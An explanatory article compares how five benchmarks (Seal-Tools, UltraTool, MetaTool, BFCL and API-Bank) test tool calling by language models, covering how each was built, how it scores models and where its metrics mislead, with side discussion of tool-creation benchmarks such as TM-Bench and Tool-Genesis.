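# How five benchmarks test tool use by language models: Seal-Tools, UltraTool, MetaTool, BFCL and API-Bank

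## How a tool call works and how the five benchmarks were built

A large language model produces text, so it cannot look up this morning's weather, book a flight or move a file on its own. Tool use, which many developers call function calling, lets it do these things through other software. A developer gives the model a list of functions, programming interfaces or plugins with a written description of each. The model names one and supplies its inputs, and ordinary software then runs it. Papers on the subject use the words API, function and plugin more or less interchangeably, and "tool" covers them all.

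Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks for this skill, meaning fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. API-Bank, MetaTool, UltraTool, Seal-Tools and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) are five of them. They measure rather different parts of the skill, and much of the difference comes from how they were built. For example, if a tool exists only as a description, it can't return a real result, so the test has to stop before the model would need to use one.

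### The parts of a tool call

A convenient first example comes from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Seal-Tools*: a tool with the name getTemperature. Suppose a user asks how warm it is in Shanghai this morning. The model receives this request together with the tool's schema, a machine-readable description that holds the tool's name, a line on its purpose, and its parameters (the inputs it takes). For getTemperature the parameters look like this:

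| Parameter | Type | Required? | Example values in the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| location | text | yes | Beijing, London, New York |
| unit | text | no | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| time_of_day | text | no | morning, afternoon, night |

The Seal-Tools schema also lists what comes out: a temperature, as a decimal number, and the unit.

The model then writes a tool call, which is structured output in place of an ordinary sentence:

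`{"api": "getTemperature", "parameters": {"location": "Shanghai", "time_of_day": "morning"}}`

The call must include the location because the schema marks it as required. It includes the time of day because the user mentioned it. It correctly omits the unit because that parameter is optional and the user expressed no preference. A model that added "Celsius" would have been guessing, though the guess would be sensible for somebody in Shanghai.

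The program around the model, not the model itself, reads the call, runs the code behind getTemperature and gets a result, say 18.5 and Celsius. The program adds that result to the conversation, and the model replies that it is about 18.5 °C in Shanghai this morning. *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) divides the same cycle into four stages, in which the model considers whether to use a tool, picks one, turns the user's input into parameters and handles the result.

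Since the model's whole contribution is a line or two of text, researchers can test a good deal of it without running any code. They compare the call with a gold answer, the call or calls that the benchmark counts as correct. For getTemperature this is the only option, because nobody ever wrote the code. (The 18.5 degrees above are invented, as they would have to be.)

### The abilities involved

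One request about one city hides most of the difficulty. With longer requests and longer lists of tools, the model needs several distinct abilities, which arise in roughly this order:

1. It breaks a complicated request into steps.
2. It notices when no tool on offer fits a step and, if the task allows, specifies the missing one as a tool skeleton, which is a schema with no code behind it.
3. It judges whether the request, or a step in its plan, needs a tool at all, an ability that goes by the name of tool awareness.
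4. It chooses the right tool from a list that also contains distractors, meaning wrong tools that the testers put there on purpose or that a search brought up.
5. It fills in the parameters, taking values from the request or from earlier results and putting them in the form that the schema demands.
6. It combines calls, either as parallel calls that do not depend on one another or as nested calls, where the output of one is an argument of a later one.
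7. It reads the results that come back and decides whether to call again, correct a mistake or reply.

Items 2 and 3 also include abstention, which means correctly making no call because none is needed, no available tool fits, or the user has left out essential information. For item 4, the model often gets help from a retriever, a separate search component. With hundreds of tools, the schemas may not fit in the prompt, so the retriever first picks a handful of candidates. If it misses the right tool, the model cannot choose it.

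### Precision, recall and F1

Many of the benchmark scores are accuracies, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy works poorly when one answer consists of several calls, some right and some wrong. Wu and colleagues score such answers by precision, recall and F1, which are common measures in information extraction.

Take a request to plan an evening out in Shanghai, with four tools in the gold answer: getTemperature, searchRestaurant, checkTrafficConditions and callTaxi. A model calls three tools, getTemperature, searchRestaurant and searchHotels. Two of its three calls are right, so its precision is 2/3, or 0.67. It found two of the four tools it needed, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. F1 combines the two in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

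F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that calls getTemperature and then stops has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The ordinary average of the two is 0.63, while F1 is 0.40.

F1 gives less protection against a model that calls too many tools. If the list holds eight tools and a model calls all of them, its precision is 0.50, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.67, higher than that of the first model with its single wrong call. If one of the unnecessary calls was cancelHotelReservation, the mistake would matter much more to the user than the F1 reflects.

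Wu and colleagues compute the three figures once for the tools and once more for the parameters.

### Tools that run: API-Bank

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), largely from the Chinese company Alibaba, did most of the work on *API-Bank* by hand. They began by surveying more than 500 people about what they wanted from a model with tools. Some people would define two or three tools and others hundreds. They also differed in whether they would lead the model through a task step by step or state the whole task at once and expect the model to work it out.

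API-Bank has three levels. At the first, Call, the model receives the schemas of the tools it may need. At the second, Retrieve+Call, it does not receive them and has to find a tool by sending a few keywords to another tool, API Search, which returns the single closest match. At the third, Plan+Retrieve+Call, the model does this repeatedly to complete a request that takes a chain of calls.

Engineers spent 98 person-days writing 73 working tools for API-Bank, from weather forecasts to image generation. Results from live services change over time, so models tested on different days could have received different answers. For tools that depend on outside information, the engineers therefore recorded the results at one moment and built them into the code. The databases also start every test with the same entries.

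Computer science students then wrote the dialogues, at a cost of about $8 per dialogue. Two students worked out each dialogue and two others checked it. The team discarded 21.5% of the 400 dialogues, which left 314 dialogues with 753 calls. The Call level has 214 of these dialogues and the other two levels have 50 each, so API-Bank's results on planning are based on 50 dialogues.

Li and colleagues also used ChatGPT to generate a training set. When they asked for complete dialogues in one long instruction, only 5% of the output was usable, so they split the job among five ChatGPT agents. The agents in turn invented a subject area, wrote tools for it, wrote a request, made the calls with simulated results, and checked all of it. This cut the price to ten cents a dialogue and produced 1,888 dialogues around 2,138 tools, none of which runs. Other papers tend to add these to the 73 working tools.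 Wu and colleagues, for example, credit API-Bank with 2,211 tools when they compare Seal-Tools with its predecessors.

### Tools on paper: MetaTool, Seal-Tools and UltraTool

MetaTool uses real tools, but only their names and descriptions. Huang and colleagues, who presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024, collected these for 390 plugins that OpenAI listed for ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write requests that each plugin could serve, and varied the prompts so that the requests would not all sound alike. Some prompts asked for a particular tone or level of detail, some for a user who was happy, excited, angry or depressed, and some for a request around a keyword from the plugin's description. A further round added detail to existing requests. The dataset, ToolE, holds 21,127 requests, and people checked all of them.

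Real plugins overlap, which is a serious problem when testing whether a model chooses the right tool. If two travel plugins can both find a hotel and the gold answer names one, a model that picks the other is marked wrong for a good choice. To give every single-tool request exactly one correct label, MetaTool first split up plugins that did several unrelated things, then merged plugins with similar functions into one tool.

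To test requests that need two tools, MetaTool started with five for each pair of the 15 most popular tools, or 525 before checking. It measured popularity by the number of plugins merged into a tool, which reflects what developers liked to build and not necessarily what people used.

MetaTool's data contains no parameters, so a model taking the benchmark never completes a call. The benchmark covers only the first two of the four stages.

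Wu and colleagues, at Soochow University in China, had ChatGPT invent everything in Seal-Tools. At first it kept producing the same tools, so they asked it for a list of fields and then for subfields, which gave 146 fields and 5,860 subfields. They then had it generate tools for each subfield until nothing new appeared, which produced 4,076 tools. From these, ChatGPT wrote 14,076 instances, each a request with its gold answer. Each tool has one single-tool instance, and the other 10,000 instances need several tools. Of those 10,000, 586 contain nested calls.

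Seal-Tools generates the tool call before the request. For a single-tool instance, the program picks a tool and some parameter values, and ChatGPT then writes a matching request. Without examples, ChatGPT filled the calls with vague, repetitive values that the request did not always mention, so Wu and colleagues made it write example values into every schema, such as "Beijing, London, New York" in getTemperature. ChatGPT also tended to refuse to name real entities until they told it to invent fictional ones.

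This method produces a large dataset cheaply, and its tools require more from the model than many real ones do. Only 6% of Seal-Tools' tools have no required parameter, compared with nearly 34% in ToolBench, a dataset of real web interfaces. But when ChatGPT writes a request around a given set of values, the request usually states those values explicitly, which real users do less often.

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who introduced UltraTool in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, object to this approach. (The lead authors of MetaTool and UltraTool share a surname but are different people.) They argue that if a model writes a request around a few tools drawn at random from a pool, the request may be unlike anything a person would want, and the tools may have no sensible connection. The MetaTool team had already run into this problem when pairing every tool with every other produced combinations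 like fortune-telling with currency exchange, so they kept to the 15 popular tools.

UltraTool therefore starts from requests. The team, which included several people from the Chinese company Huawei, asked experts in more than 20 domains, such as trains, flights and hotels, to write complicated requests and suggest tools that might help. GPT-4 wrote further versions of these requests, some more general and some harder, and people removed those that did not match real needs.

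GPT-4 next wrote a step-by-step plan for each request without seeing any tools. It then checked the experts' suggested tools against the request, wrote schemas for any missing tools, revised the plan, and produced a call for each step that needed one. The builders merged similar tools by hand. Six experts corrected the samples, and each sample was checked a second time.

UltraTool has 5,824 samples in 22 domains, with 2,032 tools. The original samples are in Chinese, and GPT-4 translated them into English, with manual corrections. UltraTool reserves 1,000 samples for six tests, one each for planning, noticing that a tool is missing, creating the missing tool, judging which steps need a tool, selecting tools and filling in their parameters.

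All of UltraTool's tools are skeletons, which have definitions but no working code. Huang and colleagues defend this by arguing that many real needs have no existing tool. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can run an UltraTool call to check whether it works.

### A benchmark in versions: BFCL

BFCL is a public leaderboard that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has kept extending. The group's paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, more than a year after the leaderboard went online.

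The dates below come from the project's news list, as copied in G-REPA's *Gorilla*. The item counts come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* and *BFCL-v4*, documentation pages for a software library that runs the Berkeley group's code. These pages describe the data as the library now loads it, which may differ from what the group originally released.

| Version | Date | What it added | Items added | Total |
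|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | February 26, 2024 | single requests, written by experts | 1,390 | 1,390 |
| V2 (Live) | August 20, 2024 | single requests from users and companies | 2,251 | 3,641 |
| V3 | September 21, 2024 | conversations over several turns | 800 | 4,441 |
| V4 | July 17, 2025 | web search, memory, sensitivity to format | 665 | 5,106 |

V1 has 550 items with one tool and one call (400 in Python, 100 in Java, 50 in JavaScript). Another 600 are split equally among items that offer several tools, items that require several calls, and items that do both. The last 240 offer only tools that don't fit the request. The original release was probably larger. LLM Stats, a third-party tracker, counts more than 2,000 question-answer pairs in BFCL, and EvalScope's lists no longer contain the categories from early versions that ran the model's calls.

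Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port hosted by the UK government's AI evaluators, preserves one such item. The user asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time, and the expected call is calc_binomial_probability with n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.6. Other items in these categories used outside services, and NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* tells users to get at least four access keys before running them.

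Running calls this way is slow and breaks when a service changes. For most items in V1 and V2, Patil and colleagues instead parse the call and check its structure. This is called AST matching, after the abstract syntax tree that the parser builds. It doesn't require working tools, so it can be used with thousands of them.

V2 draws on requests and schemas that users contributed. Two categories make up 86% of it. In 1,053 items the model must choose among several tools, and in 884 none of the tools fits. *ParaTool* (2026) counts 1,029 different tools in the first category. Only 40 requests need parallel calls.

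V3 runs the tools again, this time inside simulated systems. These include a file system, a social network, a set of mathematical functions and a support-ticket desk, according to *RC-GRPO* (2026). *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that the suite has 160 functions. According to *TRACE* (2026), the model makes calls over several turns and gets feedback from the system after each one.

The 800 conversations fall into four sets of 200: a base set, one in which a needed function is missing, one in which the user leaves out a needed value, and one with a long context. Many items in the altered sets have a counterpart in the base set, so the 800 tasks are not independent. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* mentions 1,000 cases, while EvalScope's current data has 800.

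V4 also appears to count the same questions more than once. It has 665 counted items, 465 on memory and 200 on web search. Prompt lengths match exactly across the sets, which suggests that the memory items are 155 questions, each run with three kinds of memory store, and the web search items are 100 questions, each run with and without text snippets in the results. The web search is live. The Berkeley group's package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, tells users to sign up for a commercial search service, so two models tested months apart may see different results for the same query. API-Bank's engineers avoided this problem by freezing their search results. LLM Reference, another tracker, last recorded V4 as the current version in late October 2026.

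### Which benchmark tests which ability

The comparison tables in the benchmark papers are inconsistent. Li and colleagues credit API-Bank with testing calling, retrieving and planning. The MetaTool paper lists it as covering whether to use a tool, the parameters and the handling of results, but not selection. The UltraTool paper lists it as covering only parameters. The tables differ mostly in how directly a test must target an ability to count as covering it.

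In the table below, "tested" means that the benchmark has items and a score aimed at the ability, and "partly" means that its items exercise the ability in a limited form or without a separate score. API-Bank is marked "partly" for choosing because its search tool returns one candidate, so the model has little to choose from. MetaTool, UltraTool and BFCL are marked "partly" for combining calls. In MetaTool, the model names two tools but doesn't fill in the arguments for either. In UltraTool, the model receives a finished plan and works through its steps. In BFCL, the single-answer items cover parallel calls, while calls that depend on earlier results are part of the multi-turn tasks.

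| Ability | API-Bank | MetaTool | UltraTool | Seal-Tools | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan before any call | not tested | not tested | tested | not tested | not tested |
| Noticing that no tool on offer fits | not tested | tested | tested | not tested | tested |
| Specifying the missing tool | not tested | not tested | tested | not tested | not tested |
| Judging whether a tool is needed | partly | tested | tested | not tested | partly |
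| Choosing the right tool | partly | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Filling in the parameters | tested | not tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Combining several calls in one answer | partly | partly | partly | tested | partly |
| Continuing once results come back | tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | tested |

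## Creating a tool that is missing

Of the five benchmarks, only UltraTool scores how well a model specifies a missing tool. Papers on the others also use the phrase "tool creation", but it refers to three different activities.

In UltraTool, the tested model writes the schema of a tool missing from its list and is scored on the result. ChatGPT also invented tools for Seal-Tools and for API-Bank's training set, but it did so before any testing, to supply material for the benchmarks. None of the five benchmarks tests whether a model can write the code that makes a tool run, but some newer ones do.

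In every benchmark except UltraTool, the model can use only the tools it is given. According to *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026), API-Bank and similar benchmarks confine agents to predefined, finite sets of tools. MetaTool and BFCL include requests that no available tool fits, but the correct response is to call no tool.

### Noticing the gap

UltraTool tests noticing that a tool is missing separately from creating one. For the noticing test, Huang and colleagues give the model a finished, correct plan and a list of eight tools, which may lack some that the plan needs. Certain steps in the plan carry a tool field, and for each of these the model writes 1 if no tool on the list fits and 0 if one does. The field already shows which steps need a tool, so the model doesn't have to work that out.

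One hotel-booking plan has two such steps, searching for rooms on given dates and booking them. The list has no tool for either, so the correct answer is 1 for both. A model that answers 1 for the search and 0 for the booking gets local credit for one of the two steps. Its global score for the sample is zero, because that score requires every step to be right.

The scoring program also checks that each answer is for the right step. In one sample, the question was whether a tool existed for step 1.3, which was to write a letter to a file. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, answered for step 1.4, which was to confirm that the letter had been saved, and received no points.

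On the Chinese data, GPT-4 (the version from November 2023) had a local score of 76.65 and a global score of 58.80. Newer models have long since overtaken that version. The local score is less impressive than it looks, because each answer is either 1 or 0 and random guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 76.65 is roughly midway between guessing and a perfect score. The lower global score isn't evidence of an additional weakness, because the average UltraTool sample has 2.74 tool calls and errors accumulate over the steps. A model that gets each step right 76.65% of the time, with independent errors, would get three steps in a row right only 45% of the time, which is below GPT-4's global score.

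### Writing the missing schema

In the creation test, the model again receives a plan and a set of tools, but the plan now marks the steps that need a new tool. For each marked step, the model writes a schema in the same format as the existing tools. A model that would not have noticed a missing tool can still do well on this test.

Many different schemas could serve the same step, so a program can't just compare the answer with a gold answer. Instead, GPT-4 reads the user's request, a reference schema and the model's schema, and gives marks from 1 to 10 on five dimensions:

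- **Format compliance:** the schema has all the parts that the reference has.
- **Accuracy:** the tool does what the user's request calls for.
- **Content reasonableness:** the descriptions are clear and grammatical, and the types make sense.
- **Executability:** the name and description express the tool's function, and the lists of parameters and results are complete.
- **Richness:** the schema offers detailed information, depth, attention to context and diversity.

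The name "executability" is misleading, because the criterion measures whether the documentation is complete, and nothing is executed. Richness is also a questionable criterion. GPT-4 was instructed to follow a principle of minimal necessity when it wrote new tools for the reference answers, and a model that follows the same sensible principle in the test may lose marks for richness.

GPT-4 also gives an overall mark, which is not the average of the five. An irrelevant or fundamentally wrong answer gets 1, an answer about as good as the reference gets 7 or 8, and only a much better one gets 9 or 10. The instructions set the reference's mark at 8. UltraTool's published scores are out of 100 and are apparently these marks multiplied by ten. If so, a model that reproduced every reference exactly would score about 80.

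Huang and colleagues give an example of an incomplete answer, again by Vicuna-7B. The plan has a step for backing up a file, but no tool on the list can do it.

| Part of the schema | Reference | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | file_backup | backup_original_file |
| Description | Used for backing up specified files. | Backup original file |
| Parameters | source_file_path (text), backup_file_path (text) | none |
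| Results | status (true or false) | none |

The model identified the missing tool and gave it a relevant name and description. But the tool can't be used, because it has no parameters for the file's location or the copy's destination. It also returns no result, so the agent couldn't tell whether the backup had worked. By the judge's definitions, the answer should score poorly on format compliance and executability. The name is also a little too specific, since "original file" comes from this particular plan, whereas file_backup would suit any request that involves a backup.

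GPT-4 had the highest overall score for creation on the Chinese data. Here it is next to Qwen-72B, a large open model, and Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen-72B:

| Model | Format | Accuracy | Content | Executability | Richness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.87 | 70.95 | 74.54 | 68.60 | 59.11 | 65.55 |
| Qwen-72B | 69.96 | 66.86 | 70.04 | 64.08 | 55.72 | 61.80 |
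| Mistral-7B | 58.18 | 55.53 | 57.84 | 52.61 | 45.53 | 50.95 |

Size helps, but it isn't everything. Mistral-7B did better than LLaMA2-70B, which has ten times its parameters and scored 46.03.

Part of the gap between Qwen-72B and Mistral-7B comes from formatting rather than tool design. Answers must be in JSON, a strict text format for structured data, and a single missing bracket can make an answer unreadable. In the creation test, 99.3% of Qwen-72B's answers were valid JSON, against 89.0% of Mistral-7B's. Invalid answers seem to count as zero. The weakest model, LLaMA2-7B, averaged 3.24, which is less than it would get if every answer received the judge's lowest mark. If invalid answers do count as zero, Mistral-7B averaged about 57 on its valid answers and Qwen-72B about 62, which narrows the gap from eleven points to five.

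### GPT-4 as drafter, judge and candidate

In the creation test, GPT-4 drafted the reference schemas, except where the experts had already suggested a suitable tool. It also judges the answers against those references and is itself the top-ranked candidate. A model may well favor schemas that resemble its own, so GPT-4 could benefit both from the references and from its role as judge.

Huang and colleagues have two replies. One is that people corrected the data, but this helps less with schemas than with the rest. The written guideline for the six experts has seven points, which cover the logic of the plan, the steps that need a tool, the choice of tool and the values in the calls. It includes no instruction to revise schemas, and the experts were supposed to change the original plan as little as possible. The builders did rewrite some schemas when they merged similar tools by hand, but a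 schema without a near-duplicate could keep GPT-4's wording.

In its other reply, the team compares GPT-4's marks with those of human experts, who marked 140 samples from all 14 tested models on the same dimensions. It reports a high correlation between the two sets of marks, on every dimension and overall.

So the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, but it may still favor GPT-4. The 14 models range from some that hardly produce a readable schema to some that nearly match the reference, and any competent judge would rank those extremes correctly. If the samples are spread evenly across the models, only about ten of the 140 are GPT-4's answers. Suppose the judge agreed perfectly with the humans except that it added a full point to each of those ten. The correlation over all 140 samples would still be above 0.99, as long as the human marks had a standard deviation of at least two points.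 GPT-4 leads Qwen-72B by less than 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so a much smaller bias could produce that lead.

However, GPT-4 also leads UltraTool's overall ranking, and seven of the nine scores behind that ranking compare outputs directly with the reference, without a judge. So it was probably a strong model for these tasks, though it drafted the references there too. For creation, the large differences in the results look reliable, but the order of the top few models doesn't. Comparing the average human marks for GPT-4 and Qwen-72B would be a better check than a correlation.

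Even a fairer judge would only be reading a description, since UltraTool's tools can't be run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope to simulate the tools or collect ones that run. Until then, a schema can score well and be impossible to implement. For example, a tool called refund_any_ticket might take a ticket number and return whether the refund succeeded. Its name is clear and its parameters are sensible, but no airline is likely to offer it. Even the reference for file_backup leaves questions open, such as whether the tool may overwrite an older backup.

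### Testing created tools by running them

Language models were writing working tools by 2023, in *CREATOR* (Qian and colleagues) and *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai and colleagues). In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025) argue that such systems could produce only simple tools because they wrote each one from scratch and couldn't install software or work with files.

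Their own benchmark, TM-Bench, has 15 tasks, most of them medical, that build on existing research code. Each task consists of a one-sentence description, a link to a code repository, a list of parameters with one example call, and a description of the expected output. The system has to install the repository on a clean machine and write a function that does the task. Wölflein and colleagues then run the function on two or three new inputs and check the results with unit tests, which are automatic checks of, for example, an output's dimensions or the range of its values. The system doesn't see any of the 124 tests while it works. A tool counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests.

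Their system, ToolMaker, built 12 of the 15 tools correctly, at an average cost of $0.94. OpenHands, a general software engineering agent, built 3 correctly, at $0.15 per tool. Both used GPT-4o. For seven tasks, OpenHands didn't complete the installation.

ToolMaker's failures are directly relevant to UltraTool's method, in which the judge sees only the tool's schema. Before it finishes, ToolMaker runs its function on the example and has GPT-4o decide whether the output looks plausible. If not, ToolMaker diagnoses the error and rewrites the code. In a task on verifying a biomarker in pathology images, GPT-4o accepted the output after one round of corrections, but the tool then failed both of the new runs. So a model's approval was not enough even when the model could see real output.

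Another tool, which predicts protein structure, passed two of three runs. The third input contained a masked position. The example had none, so the specification was incomplete and the original code was a reasonable response to it. When the team added a masked position to the example and started again, the new tool passed every run.

TM-Bench avoids the problem of impossible tools because its builders first checked that they could install and use each repository themselves. But it is small, and it supplies the list of parameters, so, unlike UltraTool, it doesn't test whether the model can design the interface.

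Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) cover the whole sequence in *Tool-Genesis*, from a description of what users need, through the schemas and the code, to other tasks that an agent solves with the finished tools. They present their benchmark as the only one of its kind that requires a model to generate schemas, but their comparison leaves out UltraTool, which they cite elsewhere.

They built *Tool-Genesis* from 86 public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Each server is a program that offers a set of related tools, 508 in all. The model gets a description in ordinary language, without schemas, and has to write a replacement for the server. The evaluation has four levels:

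1. The server returns a valid list of tools, and it starts and responds.
2. The schemas match those of the original server. A program pairs up similar tools and computes an F1 score.
3. The tools pass unit tests, 9,441 in total, many of them recorded from calls to the original server. A harder set adds extreme and invalid inputs.
4. A fixed agent based on a small model, Qwen3-14B, uses the new tools on the benchmark's 2,150 tasks, and a language model judges the outcome. The agent also attempts the tasks with the original tools, for comparison.

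Each model took the test in two ways. In a single pass, it wrote everything at once. As a code agent, it had up to ten steps in which it could run its code and repair it. Several figures in the running text of *Tool-Genesis* disagree with its main table, and these are from the table:

| Model | Way of working | Server starts | Schemas match | Unit tests | Harder unit tests | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
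| GPT-5.1 | single pass | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.281 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.1 | code agent | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.421 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | single pass | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | code agent | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.255 | 0.581 |

Gemini 3 Flash did far better when it could run the code. Its single-pass schema score is probably a poor measure of its schemas, because a server that doesn't start seems to earn no credit for them. For every model in the table, the schema score is no higher than the share of servers that start.

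The code-agent rows are the most relevant to UltraTool. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.912 for how closely its schemas matched the originals, but only 0.255 on the harder tests of the code behind them. A model can evidently be much better at specifying a tool than at building it. Both models have successors, so the scores will date quickly.

The size of that gap depends partly on the scoring. Half of each unit test score depends on whether the output has the same field names as the expected output, and the other half on how similar the two texts are. A tool that works but uses its own field names can therefore score much lower than one that returns the wrong price in the right field.

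Xia and colleagues describe the figure for later tasks as success relative to the original tools, but their formula divides the shortfall from 1 with the original tools by the shortfall with the new ones. An agent that scored 0.9 with the original tools and 0.6 with the new ones would get 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The 0.604 for GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the tasks, and it is safer to use the column only to compare models.

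Reusing tools can also help when no model writes them. In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) look for sequences of calls that agents keep repeating, such as finding an employee and then fetching one of that person's documents. An algorithm combines each common sequence into a single tool, using human experts' rules about which sequences are equivalent. With these tools, agents needed up to 11.9% fewer calls to the language model, and their success rate rose by up to 4.2 percentage points. This supports the idea that new tools are worth keeping, though the gains are modest and the test doesn't measure a model's ability to create them.

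All of this leaves out many of the tools that UltraTool's users would want. Xia and colleagues excluded servers that need access credentials for outside services, because they wanted to run everything safely in isolation. A model could write a good schema and even good code for a step like booking a hotel room, but the tool would work only if a hotel or booking service gave it access.

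## Deciding whether to call a tool at all

Many requests don't need a tool. A model that calls tools too readily wastes time and money on easy questions and may act on a guess, while one that calls them too rarely will make up facts it should have looked up, such as this morning's weather. The decision is hard to test, partly because there are three different reasons to make no call, and each has its own correct response.

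| Reason to make no call | Example | Correct response | Tests in the five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can answer unaided | a question about the capital of France | answer it | MetaTool's awareness test, UltraTool's usage-awareness test |
| No tool on offer fits | a request for a refund, when the tools only search for flights | say so, or help without a tool | MetaTool's reliability subtask, BFCL's irrelevance and missing-function items |
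| The user has left out a required value | a request to book a table, with no restaurant or time | ask for it | BFCL's missing-parameter items |

UltraTool's test of noticing a missing tool also belongs in the middle row.

Seal-Tools has no items of any of these kinds. Every gold answer contains at least one call, so a model never loses points for calling a tool every time. API-Bank's conversations include ordinary replies as well as calls, so a model has to decide when to call, but API-Bank has no separate score for that decision and no items in which the right tool is missing.

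### MetaTool's yes-or-no test

In MetaTool's awareness test, the model sees a user's request but no list of tools. The prompt names four reasons why the model might need a tool: live or external data, special kinds of input or output such as audio, tasks beyond its own ability, and personalization or interaction with the user. The model answers yes or no and briefly explains why. Huang and colleagues leave out the list because the tools on it could influence the answer.

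MetaTool's test has 515 requests that need a tool, taken from the benchmark's own data, and 515 that don't, taken from public collections of everyday instructions and common-sense questions. Two experts settled the clear cases. The team first gave unclear ones, such as complex calculations and summaries of long texts, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 couldn't do the task, the request counted as needing a tool. Otherwise eight models tried it, and if all of them did well, it counted as not needing one. The team discarded requests that only some models could handle.

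Discarding them makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the borderline cases, where a model's judgment of its own limits matters most. The remaining requests should be fairly easy to classify, but the models of 2023 still made strange mistakes. ChatGPT said it could set a reminder for a 10 a.m. meeting without a tool, and Vicuna said it needed a tool to write a fun math question for children.

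### A model that always says yes

Half of the 1,030 requests need a tool. A model that answers yes to everything therefore has an accuracy of 50%, a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 1 / (0.50 + 1) ≈ 0.667

So an F1 of 66.7 requires no judgment at all. Here is that baseline next to some of the published results, with no examples in the prompt and with five:

| Model | Examples | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
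|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | – | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 66.67 |
| Llama2-7b | 5 | 50.39 | 50.55 | 99.03 | 66.93 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0 | 61.17 | 82.49 | 28.35 | 42.20 |
| Vicuna-13b | 5 | 55.15 | 52.92 | 96.89 | 68.45 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 74.85 | 69.63 | 88.16 | 77.81 |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 79.71 | 73.98 | 91.65 | 81.87 |

Llama2-7b answered that a tool was needed for 510 of the 515 requests that needed one, a recall of 99.03%. Its precision implies that it gave the same answer for about 500 of the 515 requests that didn't. Its F1 is respectable even though it almost never distinguished between the two kinds of request.

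Five examples raised Vicuna-13b's F1 by 26 points but lowered its accuracy by 6, as it went from rarely answering yes to nearly always answering yes. Huang and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that examples generally improve tool awareness. That seems right for ChatGPT, whose F1 and accuracy both rose, but for Vicuna-13b the examples mostly replaced one default answer with another.

On a balanced set like this one, accuracy is the safer measure. In general, if a share p of the requests need a tool, a model that always says yes gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.95 when nine requests in ten need a tool and 0.18 when one in ten does, so an F1 means little without knowing p.

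Precision in real use also depends on the share of requests that need a tool. With five examples, ChatGPT said yes to 91.65% of the requests that needed a tool and to about 32% of those that didn't. If an assistant with the same error rates received 1,000 requests, 100 of which needed a tool, it would make about 92 necessary calls and 290 unnecessary ones. Its precision would be 24%, compared with 74% on the test.

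### UltraTool's step-by-step version

UltraTool asks the same question about each step in a plan. The model receives a finished plan without a list of tools, and for each of the lowest-level steps it writes 1 if the step needs a tool and 0 if it doesn't. One plan for changing an alarm has three such steps:

| Step | Correct answer | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Get the original alarm time (7 o'clock tomorrow morning) | 0 | 1 |
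| Find the alarm and change it to 8 o'clock, daily | 1 | 0 |
| Confirm that the change succeeded | 0 | no answer |

The top step needs no tool because the request already contains the time. The bottom label is more debatable, since a model could reasonably check the alarm with another call. But UltraTool's tools usually return a status, and the gold answer requires only reading it, so a more cautious model would lose the point.

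A model that answered 0 (no tool needed) for every step in UltraTool's test would be right at most about 78% of the time, because the average plan has 12.27 steps and 2.74 tool calls. The true figure is lower, since some of the 12.27 steps are headings that the model doesn't label. On the Chinese data, GPT-3.5 had a local score of 79.75, barely above 78%, while GPT-4 had 89.76.

A model that always answers 0 would get a global score of zero, because every UltraTool sample has at least one tool call. GPT-4's global score was 60.70 and GPT-3.5's was 25.90. Mistral-7B, a far smaller model, scored 37.00, although its local score of 81.30 was close to GPT-3.5's. These figures, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, are useful mainly for showing how differently the two scores can rank the same models.

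### Whether a request needs a tool depends on the model

The main objection to both tests is that whether a request needs a tool depends on the model, so the answer can change over time. MetaTool acknowledges in an appendix that models with special training or with image and audio input may no longer need some of the tools. For that reason, two experts recorded why a model would need each tool.

Those reasons help to show which labels will stay correct. A request for tomorrow's air quality will always need a tool because no training data can contain the answer, and so will setting an alarm, because a model can't do it by writing text. But MetaTool also counted long summaries and information extraction among the tasks that models couldn't yet do well, and current models do both routinely. If a request like that has a "needs a tool" label from 2023, a current model that correctly answers no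 is marked wrong.

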